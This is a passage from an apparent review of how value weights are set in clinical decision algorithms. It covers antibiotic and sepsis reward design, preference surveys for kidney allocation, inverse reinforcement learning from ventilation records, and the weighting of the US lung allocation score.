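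| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy that gives more weight to effectiveness | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy that gives more weight to avoiding resistance | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies did better than the doctors on both goals. A hospital that cared only about these two goals could therefore prefer either policy to its current practice without deciding how to weigh one goal against the other. But doctors may have had other reasons for a prescription, such as an allergy, and the study tested whether drugs worked against the bacteria in the laboratory without measuring whether patients felt better.

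Choosing between the two policies requires a value judgement. For every 1,000 women, the policy that avoids resistance leads to 18 more ineffective treatments and 295 fewer broad-spectrum prescriptions, or about 16 fewer prescriptions for each extra ineffective treatment. Someone who thinks one ineffective treatment is worse than about 16 broad-spectrum prescriptions should choose the other policy. This decision is for the hospital or health service to make, as with the common weight for resistance in the previous section.

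The weight inside the reward has a practical meaning too. Let ω be the weight on effectiveness and 1 − ω the weight on avoiding broad-spectrum drugs. A broad-spectrum drug then earns the higher reward only if its chance of working exceeds that of the best alternative by more than

(1 − ω)/ω

The difference has to be about 14 percentage points when ω is 0.88, a value the researchers used in one analysis, and about 9 when ω is 0.92. A committee of doctors could discuss these percentage-point differences much more easily than the weights.

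Boominathan and colleagues also let the program leave some decisions to doctors, and added a small bonus to its reward whenever it did. A larger bonus meant fewer interruptions for doctors. When the program left 85% of cases to them, it reduced ineffective treatment by 3.1 percentage points in the remaining cases, compared with 2.0 points when it left 45%. It had learned to step in where doctors made the most mistakes. But the size of the bonus is another weight that has to be chosen, trading better prescriptions against fewer alerts.

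### Limits and forbidden actions

One of Boominathan and colleagues' methods uses a constraint instead of a weight. It caps the share of patients who receive broad-spectrum drugs, then looks for the policy with the fewest ineffective treatments within that limit. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to illnesses such as type 2 diabetes, where aggressive treatment can help more but also raises the risk of acute harm. Its method maximises the benefit while keeping the risk below a fixed limit at each stage of treatment. If the limit applied only to the total risk, a policy could include a dangerous first stage as long as the second was unusually safe.

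Constraints can select options that weighted sums miss. In this section's opening example, the patient might set a minimum level of functioning and then seek as much relief as possible.

| Minimum functioning | Treatment with the most relief |
|---|---|
| 3 or lower | A |
| Above 3, up to 5 | C |
| Above 5, up to 7 | B |

The patient who needs a score of 5 to keep her job now gets C. But the table shows that the recommendation depends on the minimum, so setting that constraint is still a value choice. Similarly, a hospital that lowered its limit on broad-spectrum drugs from about 30% to 1% would accept the 18 extra treatment failures per 1,000 women, even if nobody mentioned an exchange rate.

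A limit can still be easier to discuss than a weight, since people can understand "no more than a 1% risk of a severe reaction" without knowing how the software works. But a limit treats all results on the same side of it as equally acceptable. With a 1% limit, the program will choose a treatment with a 0.99% risk over a slightly less beneficial one with no risk, and will reject a much more beneficial treatment with a 1.01% risk.

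Some actions should never be available, such as giving a drug to a patient with a known life-threatening allergy to it. It is safer to remove the drug from the list of options before the program compares them than to rely on a large penalty for a severe reaction. Zhao warns that such a penalty isn't enough, because the program can trade it against other rewards. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and the program estimates the probability of a severe reaction at 1%. The expected penalty is then only 1 point, so the program will recommend the drug if its expected benefit is 2 points. A penalty of 10,000 points would make this much less likely, but it could also outweigh the other goals, as the 100 points for survival did in the ventilator study.

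Zhao adds that a limit on average harm may not be enough if a rare violation is severe. A policy could keep severe reactions to 1% of all patients by exposing one patient in fifty to a 50% risk and everyone else to none. Preventing this requires a limit on the risk of each action, or a doctor who can refuse an action.

Forbidding an action is also a value judgement, since it means that no benefit could justify the risk. That may be wrong for a patient who will probably die without a forbidden drug. A system that forbids actions therefore needs a way for a doctor to override the ban, and the doctor should have to do so deliberately.

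### Putting one goal first

Goals can also be ranked, so that a less important goal matters only when treatments tie on a more important one. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) argues that experts often find it difficult to combine outcomes into a single score, and can hardly predict how their choice of score will affect the recommended treatment. It describes a common alternative from clinical trials, the win ratio. Researchers pair a patient who received the treatment with one who didn't and compare them on the most important outcome, such as death. If they tie, the researchers compare them on the next outcome. The win ratio is the number of pairs won by the treated patient divided by the number won by the untreated patient.

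A strict priority ordering gives the first goal unlimited weight. If relief comes first, a treatment that scores 8.1 for relief and 0 for functioning ranks above treatment A, which scores 8 and 3, and few patients would agree with that ranking.

The obvious solution of ignoring small differences can leave no best treatment. Suppose that relief comes first and functioning second, and that a difference of up to 2 points in relief counts as a tie. A beats B because its relief is 3 points higher. B ties with C on relief and beats it on functioning. C ties with A on relief and beats it on functioning, so every treatment loses to one of the others. Lizotte and Laber encountered a related problem when they tried to ignore small differences over more than two decisions, and they had to modify their definition to get a consistent ranking.

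For a single decision, the program only needs to compare every treatment with the one that gives the most relief. If it keeps all treatments within 2 points of A and picks the one with the best functioning, it chooses C. It would choose A with a margin of 1 point and B with a margin of 3. The margin is therefore a value choice too, and the patient should know about it.

### Browsing treatment plans in radiotherapy

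Radiotherapy departments already use software that keeps goals apart. The beams have to deliver a high dose to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. With prostate cancer, for example, protecting the rectum better may mean more radiation to the bladder. Traditionally, a planner gives each goal a weight, waits for the software to calculate a plan, checks the doses, and tries again with different weights.

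Several commercial planning systems now offer an alternative. The software first calculates a set of plans on or near the Pareto front. The planner then moves a slider to lower the dose to one organ and watches how the other doses change. The planner can see how much a little more protection for the rectum would raise the dose to the bladder, and stop when the trade-off no longer seems worthwhile, without having to put a number on the organs' relative importance.

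This works well in radiotherapy partly because planners can blend plans. Averaging the beam intensities of two plans also averages their doses, so the planner can choose almost any point between them. This makes the gap that hid treatment C much less of a problem. Doctors usually can't blend two drugs this way, because a third of one and two-thirds of the other may have quite different effects from the weighted average of the two.

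Radiotherapy software can also calculate the dose to each organ fairly accurately before treatment begins. A sepsis system has to estimate the results of each option from past records, and if confounding makes those estimates wrong, a slider will let the doctor explore trade-offs that don't exist. Even in radiotherapy, the sliders show doses rather than outcomes, and a patient would need help to understand what a higher dose to the bladder might mean for her life. A planner or doctor usually moves the sliders.

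Treatment systems that learn from patient data have been used much less in practice. Lizotte and colleagues, Laber and colleagues, and Boominathan and colleagues all tested their methods on data from past patients, but didn't study whether doctors and patients made better decisions when they could see a range of weights, a set of treatments or a series of policies. The 2025 ventilator system, IntelliLung, is closer to hospital use, but it combines its goals in a fixed sum.

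*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, published in March 2026, accounts for cases where patients and healthcare providers want different things. Earlier methods, including one that balances quality of life against survival, adapted treatment to the patient's preferences but didn't represent such disagreements. The study tested PiPrO in simulation, so it can't show whether the approach would help a real patient and doctor who disagree.

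## How can weights be learned from people?

An algorithm can treat survival and side effects separately, but eventually somebody has to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Researchers can learn how people weigh such outcomes by asking them, usually with hypothetical choices, or by working out which weights would explain what they do. Asking lets researchers isolate a single trade-off, but respondents face no consequences for careless answers. Decisions in hospitals have real consequences, but factors other than values also shape them.

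### Four ways to ask

In the standard gamble, an interviewer changes the odds of cure and death until the respondent finds the gamble as good as living with her condition for certain. The earlier example of the cancer patient used this method, and her willingness to accept a 10% risk of death gave survival with lasting damage a utility of 0.9. The method can also be used to check the stroke reward described earlier, which made severe disability two-thirds as bad as death, giving it a utility of 1/3. A patient who agreed with that value would be indifferent between living with severe disability and having a treatment with a one-in-three chance of curing her and a two-in-three chance of killing her.

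The time trade-off replaces risk with time. People say how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with the disability. Someone with a utility of 1/3 would answer three years and four months. The two methods can give different results for the same person. Someone who hates gambling with her life will refuse most standard gambles, which makes the disability look milder than when she trades years.

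A discrete choice experiment can cover several goals at once. Each question describes two treatments that differ in, for example, survival and side effects, and the respondent picks one. Suppose 100 people compare a strong cancer treatment with a mild one. The strong treatment raises the risk of lasting nerve damage by 10 percentage points. When it also adds six months of life, 80 people choose it, and when it adds only two months, 20 do. A standard model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of choosing a treatment equals its advantage in value. If a is the value of an extra month and b is the harm of the extra risk, then

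6a − b = ln(80/20) = 1.39

2a − b = ln(20/80) = −1.39

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 4a = 2.77, so a is 0.69 and b is 2.77. The extra risk is therefore as bad as losing four months of life (2.77/0.69). A designer could put this exchange rate directly into a reward function.

In pairwise comparison, people compare the goals themselves rather than treatments. A respondent might say that survival is three times as important as comfort, and comfort twice as important as cost. The weights are then in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. American transplant officials used this method in developing the lung score. It is quick, but "three times as important" doesn't specify how much survival or comfort is at stake. Comfort may matter much less than survival if the treatments differ by a little nausea, and much more if they differ by constant pain. A discrete choice experiment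 avoids this problem by stating the amounts, but it requires more questions.

### From public choices to kidney priorities

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, turned survey responses into a working algorithm. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets may tie. For example, if one pair can swap with either of two others, two patients get a kidney in both cases and a third goes without. The researchers wanted public judgements to break these ties.

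The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which characteristics of patients ought to count. Age came up 80 times, health related to behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and other health problems 44 times. Nothing else came up more than 18 times. The question had given age as an example, which probably raised its total. The researchers then invented eight patients, each of whom was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each chose between the two patients in all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices in total.

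The team turned the choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which chatbot developers also use to learn from raters' preferences. In this model, if two patients have scores p and q, a participant picks the first with probability p/(p + q). The table shows five of the eight scores, with the highest set to 1.

| Imaginary patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
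| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means that a participant would pick her over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236). As Freedman and colleagues point out, it doesn't mean that saving her is four times as important. If everybody thought that one patient had a very slightly better claim than another, everybody would choose her, and the gap between the scores would be enormous.

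This is a good reason to use the scores only to break ties. The program first finds the maximum number of transplants possible, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score. Without the first step, it could choose one transplant for a patient like the first in the table over nine for patients like the third, whose scores total only 0.93. The survey didn't include choices like that.

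The researchers simulated five years of matching 20 times. The program found a kidney for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. With them, it matched patients of the most popular type nearly twice as often as those of the least popular. Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The researchers then kept the order but made the scores almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. When weights only break ties, the results depend mostly on the order of the patients. Designers of a sepsis reward can't rely on order alone, because their weights determine how much organ failure is worth accepting for a better chance of survival.

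Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange. One reason they give is that participants had no medical advice. A participant who passed over the patient with cancer may have thought that patient would die soon anyway. In that case the choice reflects a prediction about survival as well as a value, and a doctor who explained the prognosis might have changed it.

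### Do people give the same answer twice?

In the cancer example, 80 of 100 people chose the strong treatment when it added six months. Perhaps 80 of them would always choose it and 20 never would, or perhaps all 100 are unsure and each would choose it four times out of five. The model calculates the same weight in both cases. To find out which is true, researchers have to ask the same person the same question more than once.

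Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with imaginary kidney patients. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

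In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The software asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. People were least consistent when the two patients scored almost equally under the weights the researchers had estimated for that person.

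Researchers learn the most about people's weights from close calls, where answers are also most likely to change from one day to the next. Knowing that someone would accept a higher risk of nerve damage for ten more years of life tells researchers little about how much risk she would accept for a given gain in survival. They need to know whether she would accept it for three more months, or for five.

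Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Imperfect fitting accounts for some of the disagreement, since models of an artificial participant who always followed one rule agreed on only 89%.

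The samples were small, but a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over time, considering fewer characteristics, while others varied without any clear direction. A designer should treat these people differently. If someone wavers because she is tired, averaging her answers reduces the noise. If she has changed her mind after reflection, her latest answer is the better guide, because an average would give weight to a view she has abandoned. But, as Keswani and colleagues note, it is hard to tell from choices alone why someone's preferences changed.

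Asking people for the reasons behind their judgements can help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about similar kidney cases. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of some judgements. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, a person might ignore a patient's drinking below some level and count it heavily above that level. A weighted sum would count every drink a little, so it could get that person's judgement wrong for both light and heavy drinkers.

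Software can shorten a survey by choosing each question based on earlier answers. But *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that how well this works depends on the software's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. For decisions as grave as who gets a kidney, Boerstler and colleagues instead recommend repeating the difficult questions on different days. This takes more time, and people drop out. Only 29 of the 82 people who joined their second study answered everything.

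### Working backwards from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to recover the weights behind doctors' decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give them.

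They used the records of 707 admissions to intensive care in Boston in which patients received the sedative propofol. At each step, a doctor could have the patient on or off the ventilator, at one of four levels of sedation, which makes eight possible actions. The researchers wrote a reward function with seven terms and left the weights open. They then assumed that doctors usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest total future reward. If Q is that total for an action, the probability of choosing the action is proportional to

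e^(αQ)

where α sets how reliably doctors pick the best option. With α at 1, an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

The program starts with a set of weights, finds the best policy for them, and calculates how probable the doctors' recorded actions would be under that policy. It then tries slightly different weights and keeps them if they make the recorded actions more probable. Occasionally it keeps them even if they don't, so that it doesn't get stuck. The weights settled at these values.

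| Term in the reward | Recovered weight |
|---|---|
| Breathing, heart rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in those measurements | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it when oxygen criteria aren't met | 0.08 |
| Further time on it | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.02 |

Yu, Liu and Zhao conclude that doctors care most about keeping patients stable and limiting their time on the ventilator. But the evidence for the weights they learned is thin. In new cases, a policy based on those weights chose the same action as the doctors 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy that weighted all seven terms equally. Three sets of random weights matched the doctors only 14% to 24% of the time, so the records rule out some weights, but they barely distinguish equal weights from the learned ones, even though one learned weight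 is 14 times another.

More data wouldn't entirely solve this, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, the shaping terms described earlier change the reward without changing which policy is best, so no record of what doctors did could show whether they had such a term in mind.

The article also describes the term with the largest weight as a cost, but the printed formula adds it to the reward. If the program used the formula as printed, the records would imply that doctors like to keep patients on the ventilator. The researchers excluded patients who died, and the reward has no term for death, so the weights can't show how doctors trade the risk of death against anything else.

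### Does practice show what doctors value?

Even a precise estimate may not reflect doctors' values, because what doctors do also depends on habit, staffing, incentives and mistakes. For example, doctors at two hospitals might have identical values, but one hospital has nobody available at night to take patients off ventilators safely, so its patients wait until morning. An inverse method that ignores staffing would underestimate how much that hospital's doctors care about time on the ventilator. If the hospital later hired night staff, a system trained on the recovered weight might still advise waiting.

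Yu, Liu and Zhao had a similar problem. The first method they tried compared how often certain events occurred under the doctors' policy and the program's, and it never converged. They think this was partly because length of stay and the number of times a patient went on and off the ventilator depended on the shortage of intensive care beds and on doctors' personal treatment preferences.

Mistaken forecasts cause a similar confusion. A doctor who overestimates the chance that a patient will have to go back on the ventilator acts like one who estimates it correctly but fears it more. The inverse method assumes the forecasts are right, so it attributes the whole difference to the weight. It could also reproduce an injustice. The health systems that Obermeyer and colleagues studied spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a program that inferred values from spending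 could give less weight to Black patients' health.

Doctors' decisions are worth studying because experienced doctors know things they can't put into a questionnaire, and because their decisions, unlike survey answers, affect real patients. But a weight recovered from those decisions only describes current practice, and showing that the practice is right takes a separate argument. A hospital could start a discussion by telling its doctors that they act as if an extra day on the ventilator were worth a certain risk of failure, and asking whether they agree. If they don't, either the estimate is flawed or something on the ward should change.

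### Taking weights from text

Reward functions can also be learned from what doctors write about their patients, which language models can now read in bulk. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses discharge summaries, which doctors write when a hospital stay ends, from 25,370 intensive care stays. A language model scored each stay from 1 to 5 for how well it had gone. The researchers then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward function, again with the Bradley-Terry model, to give the higher-scored stay in each pair the higher total reward.

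Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. They agreed with the language model about as closely as with one another (0.91 against 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The team trained a policy with the new reward and compared it with policies trained on survival alone and on two common formulas. When doctors' decisions were closer to the new policy's recommendations, patients spent more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner. Following the new policy was linked with survival about as strongly as following the other policies. Data on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

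Confounding may explain part of these associations. If a policy recommends modest doses, the doctors who disagree with it most will usually have sicker patients. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but patients who got worse later would still have needed more treatment.

The instructions to the language model contain many value judgements, even though nobody chose numerical weights for survival or organ failure. The instructions define the five scores roughly as follows.

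| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death that treatment might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

A sudden death ranks below a slow one. That makes sense for judging whether doctors missed a chance to save someone, but many patients would rather die quickly. The instructions also steer the model towards a 3 for patients who move to hospice or comfort-only care, the same score as a patient who leaves hospital newly dependent on dialysis. A patient who chose comfort care and received it would therefore be scored as having a poor outcome. The training method also pushes rewards further apart when the scores differ more, and the step from a slow death to survival with severe harm counts as much as the step from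 partial to good recovery.

The study describes no role for patients. Doctors wrote the summaries, researchers defined the scale and clinicians checked the results. A summary may record what a patient wanted, but the model is not instructed to judge the stay by the patient's goals.

*medR* gives the language model a larger role. The model receives statistics about each measurement in the records, such as its link with mortality, and selects which measurements the reward should use. Clinicians check the selection. The model then writes the reward function as computer code, which has to reward patient stability, give more weight to recent measurements than old ones and penalise high doses. It produces several candidate functions, and the researchers pick one that balances three tests of these aims.

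The team tried this on sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857). They estimated that the resulting policies scored 77%, 67% and 60% better than clinicians, but they calculated those scores with a reward function that another language model had written. The comparison shows that policies trained on one model's reward function also score well on another's, but not whether patients would agree with either definition of good treatment.

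A sample function for sepsis shows how weights can enter a reward without anyone justifying them. The instructions call for components of similar size, so that none dominates, and the code gives each of the three a weight of one-third. It also halves the value of a patient's condition every 48 hours, to discourage long stays. *medR* has no separate reward for survival, and the potential function's values at intermediate states cancel out, so a patient's total depends on her first and last states and on the doses she received. At the end of a 72-hour record, after discounting, even a perfect condition adds only about 0.17 points, less than a few hours at the highest doses would subtract. This may help explain why policies trained with *medR* tended to use lower doses than those trained with hand-written rewards. Lower doses may be better for patients, but neither a doctor nor a patient chose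 how heavily to weigh doses against a patient's condition.

### Combining people who disagree

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and knew exactly what everyone wants, they might still have to produce a single weight. In the cancer example, the model estimated that 10 percentage points of extra risk were as bad as losing four months of life. The 100 people could have had these firm views.

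| Extra life needed to accept the risk | People |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 |
| 3 months | 30 |
| 5 months | 30 |
| 7 months | 20 |

As in the survey, 80 people accept the risk for six extra months, but only 20 accept it for two. On average, they require four months, though nobody in the group holds that view. If software used that average to recommend a treatment that adds four and a half months, half of the patients would get a recommendation they would reject if they understood it.

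Personal weights would solve this, but they take time to find, and a shared organ list can't use them. With a vote on each decision, nobody has to invent a weight, but this group would split 50 to 50 on any treatment that added between three and five months, and the outcome could depend on whose answers had wavered that day. In the most evenly split case in Boerstler and colleagues' study, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time, while individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Voting also lets a steady majority win every time.

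Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tested an alternative in which minority views sometimes determine the ranking. She used the survey of 289 people to estimate the range of opinion rather than a single set of scores. Whenever a new pair joined the simulated exchange, the program drew a set of weights at random from that range and used it to rank the patients who might receive that donor's kidney. On average, recipients ranked 3.24 out of 8 by the weights drawn, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 when the program ignored patients' characteristics. All three versions found kidneys for about 62% of patients.

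The measure favours her method because it scores each match on the same random draws that the program used to make the match. Her statistical model also assumes that opinions cluster around a middle. If the public consisted of two opposed camps, many of the draws would fall between them, on views that few people hold.

Drawing weights at random could also give two patients with the same age, health and drinking habits different chances of a kidney, which one of them might reasonably call arbitrary. A defender of random draws could answer that the single set of scores is harsher, because it puts the same kinds of patient at the back of the queue every time.

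## Who should decide the weights?

Freedman's random draws avoid a single set of weights, but someone still has to decide whose opinions go into the draw. At least six groups have a claim to set the weights in a clinical AI system. Each knows things the others don't and has something to gain.

### Six candidates

Developers usually decide by default, because they write the objective. They know best how a program will respond to a weight, including whether it could score well by ordering fewer tests. But they have little contact with patients, and their companies have to make money. In *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) report that one developer told them work on medical AI would stop if investors saw no prospect of a return.

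Clinicians know what treatments do to people and have to answer for the results. They have had a large say in the weights so far. For example, they ranked the glucose tracings behind the glycaemia risk index and helped to design IntelliLung's reward. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) lists liability and efficiency among clinicians' main concerns. A radiologist who fears being sued over a missed cancer may want a lower threshold for a biopsy than her patients do.

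Patients have the most obvious claim, since they live with the outcome and know what it is like. People who have a disability often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do, so a survey of healthy people can produce a weight that most of those affected would reject. Macri and Roberts argue that patients' values should take priority when they conflict with those of other groups. Their argument is convincing for decisions about one patient's treatment, but it doesn't help decide which of two patients should receive a pair of lungs they both need.

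The public pays for much of healthcare, and anyone may become a patient. Someone who doesn't know whether she will one day need a liver or a heart has little reason to favour either group of patients. But she may know little about either disease, and she may want to punish people for their habits, as participants in the kidney survey may have done with heavy drinkers.

Payers, meaning governments and insurers, have to consider everyone who shares a budget, including patients who never meet the doctor making the decision. They also benefit from spending less. The care-programme software that predicted cost suited payers better than it did the sick Black patients who were not selected.

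Regulators can compare products, demand evidence and keep a system off the market. In *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025), 20 people in the UK, mostly from minority or marginalised groups, placed the main responsibility for preventing harm from medical AI on regulators. But approval typically depends on safety and performance, so a regulator could approve a sepsis system without considering how it weighs survival against organ failure. Regulators also tend to get more blame for approving a product that causes harm than for delaying one that would help.

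### Advice, votes and vetoes

A company that says it "involved patients" in setting the weights may have given them a little power or a lot. If it only consulted them, it could ignore their views. If it gave them a vote, their views counted, but they could be outvoted. If it gave them a veto, they could block a weight but not choose its replacement.

Suppose a hospital committee of seven doctors and two patients sets the weights for a sedation system. If the doctors agree with each other, they can outvote the patients. Requiring both patients to consent to any change would give each of them a veto, but using it would leave the old weights in place. A veto is therefore most useful to people who are satisfied with the current weights.

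Several groups already have an informal veto. A doctor can override a recommendation, a hospital can decline to buy the software, and a patient can refuse the treatment. However, a patient's refusal does not change the weights for anyone else.

### From a value to a reward term

Value-sensitive design, which McDougall contrasted with her own proposal, is the best-known method for turning people's values into a technical specification. Batya Friedman and colleagues introduced it in the 1990s. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) describes the method's three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat as they learn more. A hypothetical system that doses sedatives for patients on ventilators illustrates what each kind contributes.

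The conceptual investigation identifies the values at stake, the people affected and the likely conflicts. A former patient says she cared most about being awake enough to communicate with her family. Lighter sedation would make this possible, but it also distresses some patients, who may then pull out their breathing tubes. The designers therefore have to consider relatives and nurses as well as patients.

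The empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys or observation to find out what these people want. Suppose former patients say, on average, that one hour of distress cancels out the benefit of four hours awake and calm, while nurses, who have to manage the distress, say six.

In the technical investigation, the designers turn the value into something the system can measure. Nurses already record how sedated or agitated each patient is, so the designers use those records in place of "able to communicate with her family". The reward adds 1 point for each hour the patient is awake and calm, and subtracts k points for each hour of distress.

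| Plan | Calm hours awake | Hours of distress | Score if k is 4 | Score if k is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter sedation | 10 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Deeper sedation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The designers should then check whether the reward term still reflects the original value. A patient who is calm and awake at three in the morning earns a point, even though her family is at home asleep. The designers could count only visiting hours, but that would ignore any other reasons a patient has for wanting to be awake.

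Few projects in healthcare have gone this far. Long and colleagues searched for studies of applied health AI from 2022 to January 2024 that included any element of value-sensitive design, whether or not they used the term. Nine of the 819 publications qualified. Six of the nine identified values, but only two went on to analyse the context of use and build prototypes. Most addressed the concerns of individuals and professionals, especially trust, and few considered equity or justice. Going by the review's summaries, none of the nine turned a value into a weight in an objective.

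In one of the nine, researchers interviewed 17 patients, clinicians and designers about software that predicts death to identify patients who should discuss their wishes for future care. They found five conflicts between the groups. The design team responded without using numbers, by making clear that the prediction was only for starting these conversations and not for other decisions about dying patients. Long and colleagues nevertheless think the evidence is too thin to recommend value-sensitive design widely in health AI.

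### Whose values win?

In the sedation example, the method produced a reward term and two values for k, but it doesn't determine whether to use the patients' 4 or the nurses' 6. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made this criticism of value-sensitive design in *What Values in Design?* (2011), arguing that it lacks an ethical theory for handling trade-offs and moves too easily from what people happen to value to what designers ought to build.

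Friedman recommends that designers look for a solution that respects all the values in a conflict rather than choosing one. This is often good advice. For example, better pain relief might reduce distress enough for both patients and nurses to prefer lighter sedation. But once no such improvements are left and the options are on the Pareto front, more time awake means more distress, and the designers have to choose between them.

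In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018), Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren accept the criticism and recommend that designers justify their choices with an explicit ethical theory. Readers can then see the basis for a decision, but people who reject the theory will probably reject the weights too. A utilitarian might add up everyone's distress, including the nurses', while someone who puts patients' autonomy first would use 4.

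Defenders of value-sensitive design can also say that the method was meant only to reveal conflicts, and that a legitimate decision-maker should settle them. This seems right to the extent that no design method could give a software company the authority to overrule nurses or patients. It also means that a company can't justify its weights just by saying it used value-sensitive design.

### How Americans set the weights for donor lungs

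The American lung score, a published formula rather than a learned model, is the clearest case of officials setting such weights in public. Statisticians fitted its survival estimates to past patients' records, but officials chose the weights.

Before the lung Composite Allocation Score took effect in March 2023, patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first. They were ranked by an earlier score that gave the risk of dying on the waiting list twice the weight of survival in the first year after a transplant. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that a patient 248 miles away would get the lungs ahead of a higher-scoring patient 252 miles away.

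The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, wanted to replace this boundary with points for distance. In the summer of 2020, it invited people to compare six goals in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes each. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants, and patients, relatives and donors together made up 31%. Only 5%, or about ten people, came from the general public.

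The groups disagreed about the central trade-off, between urgency and survival after a transplant. Hospital staff gave urgency 56% of the combined weight, while the general public gave it 36%. According to a meeting summary from OPTN (2020), the network's own lung committee gave it about 75%. Staff of the organisations that recover and place donated organs put more weight on efficient placement than any other group. They may have understood the problem best, but inefficient placement also adds to their own workload.

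The committee discussed the public's comments and the exchange rates between goals, then planned to repeat the exercise itself. Analysts had also estimated which weights would reproduce the old rules. The table compares the results with the weights the network adopted.

| Goal | Old rules (estimate) | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
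| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Access for children | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Access for patients who are hard to match | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for past living donors | – | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The 81% is misleading because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over realistic distances, the weight was much lower. The committee's figures, as Alcorn gives them, add up to only 91%. The community figures count each of six groups equally, so about ten members of the public had as much influence as 86 hospital staff.

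Before settling the weights, the committee asked for simulations. With efficiency weighted at 10%, Valapour and colleagues predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list over two years if urgency and survival had equal weight, and 231 if urgency counted twice as much as survival. The same simulation gave 435 deaths under the old rules. The network chose equal weights, accepting 29 more predicted deaths on the waiting list in return for more transplants for the patients likely to live longest afterwards. Predicted survival two years after a transplant was similar either way, so any gain in years of life would have to come later.

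*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) set out the proposal for the network's Board. Because the final formula is public, anyone can calculate how it trades one factor against another. In the 2023 version, five years of expected survival after a transplant earned 25 points, or 5 points a year, so the 20 points given to a child equalled four extra years.

Urgency follows a curve. If d is the number of days that a patient would be expected to live over the next year without a transplant, she gets

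25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

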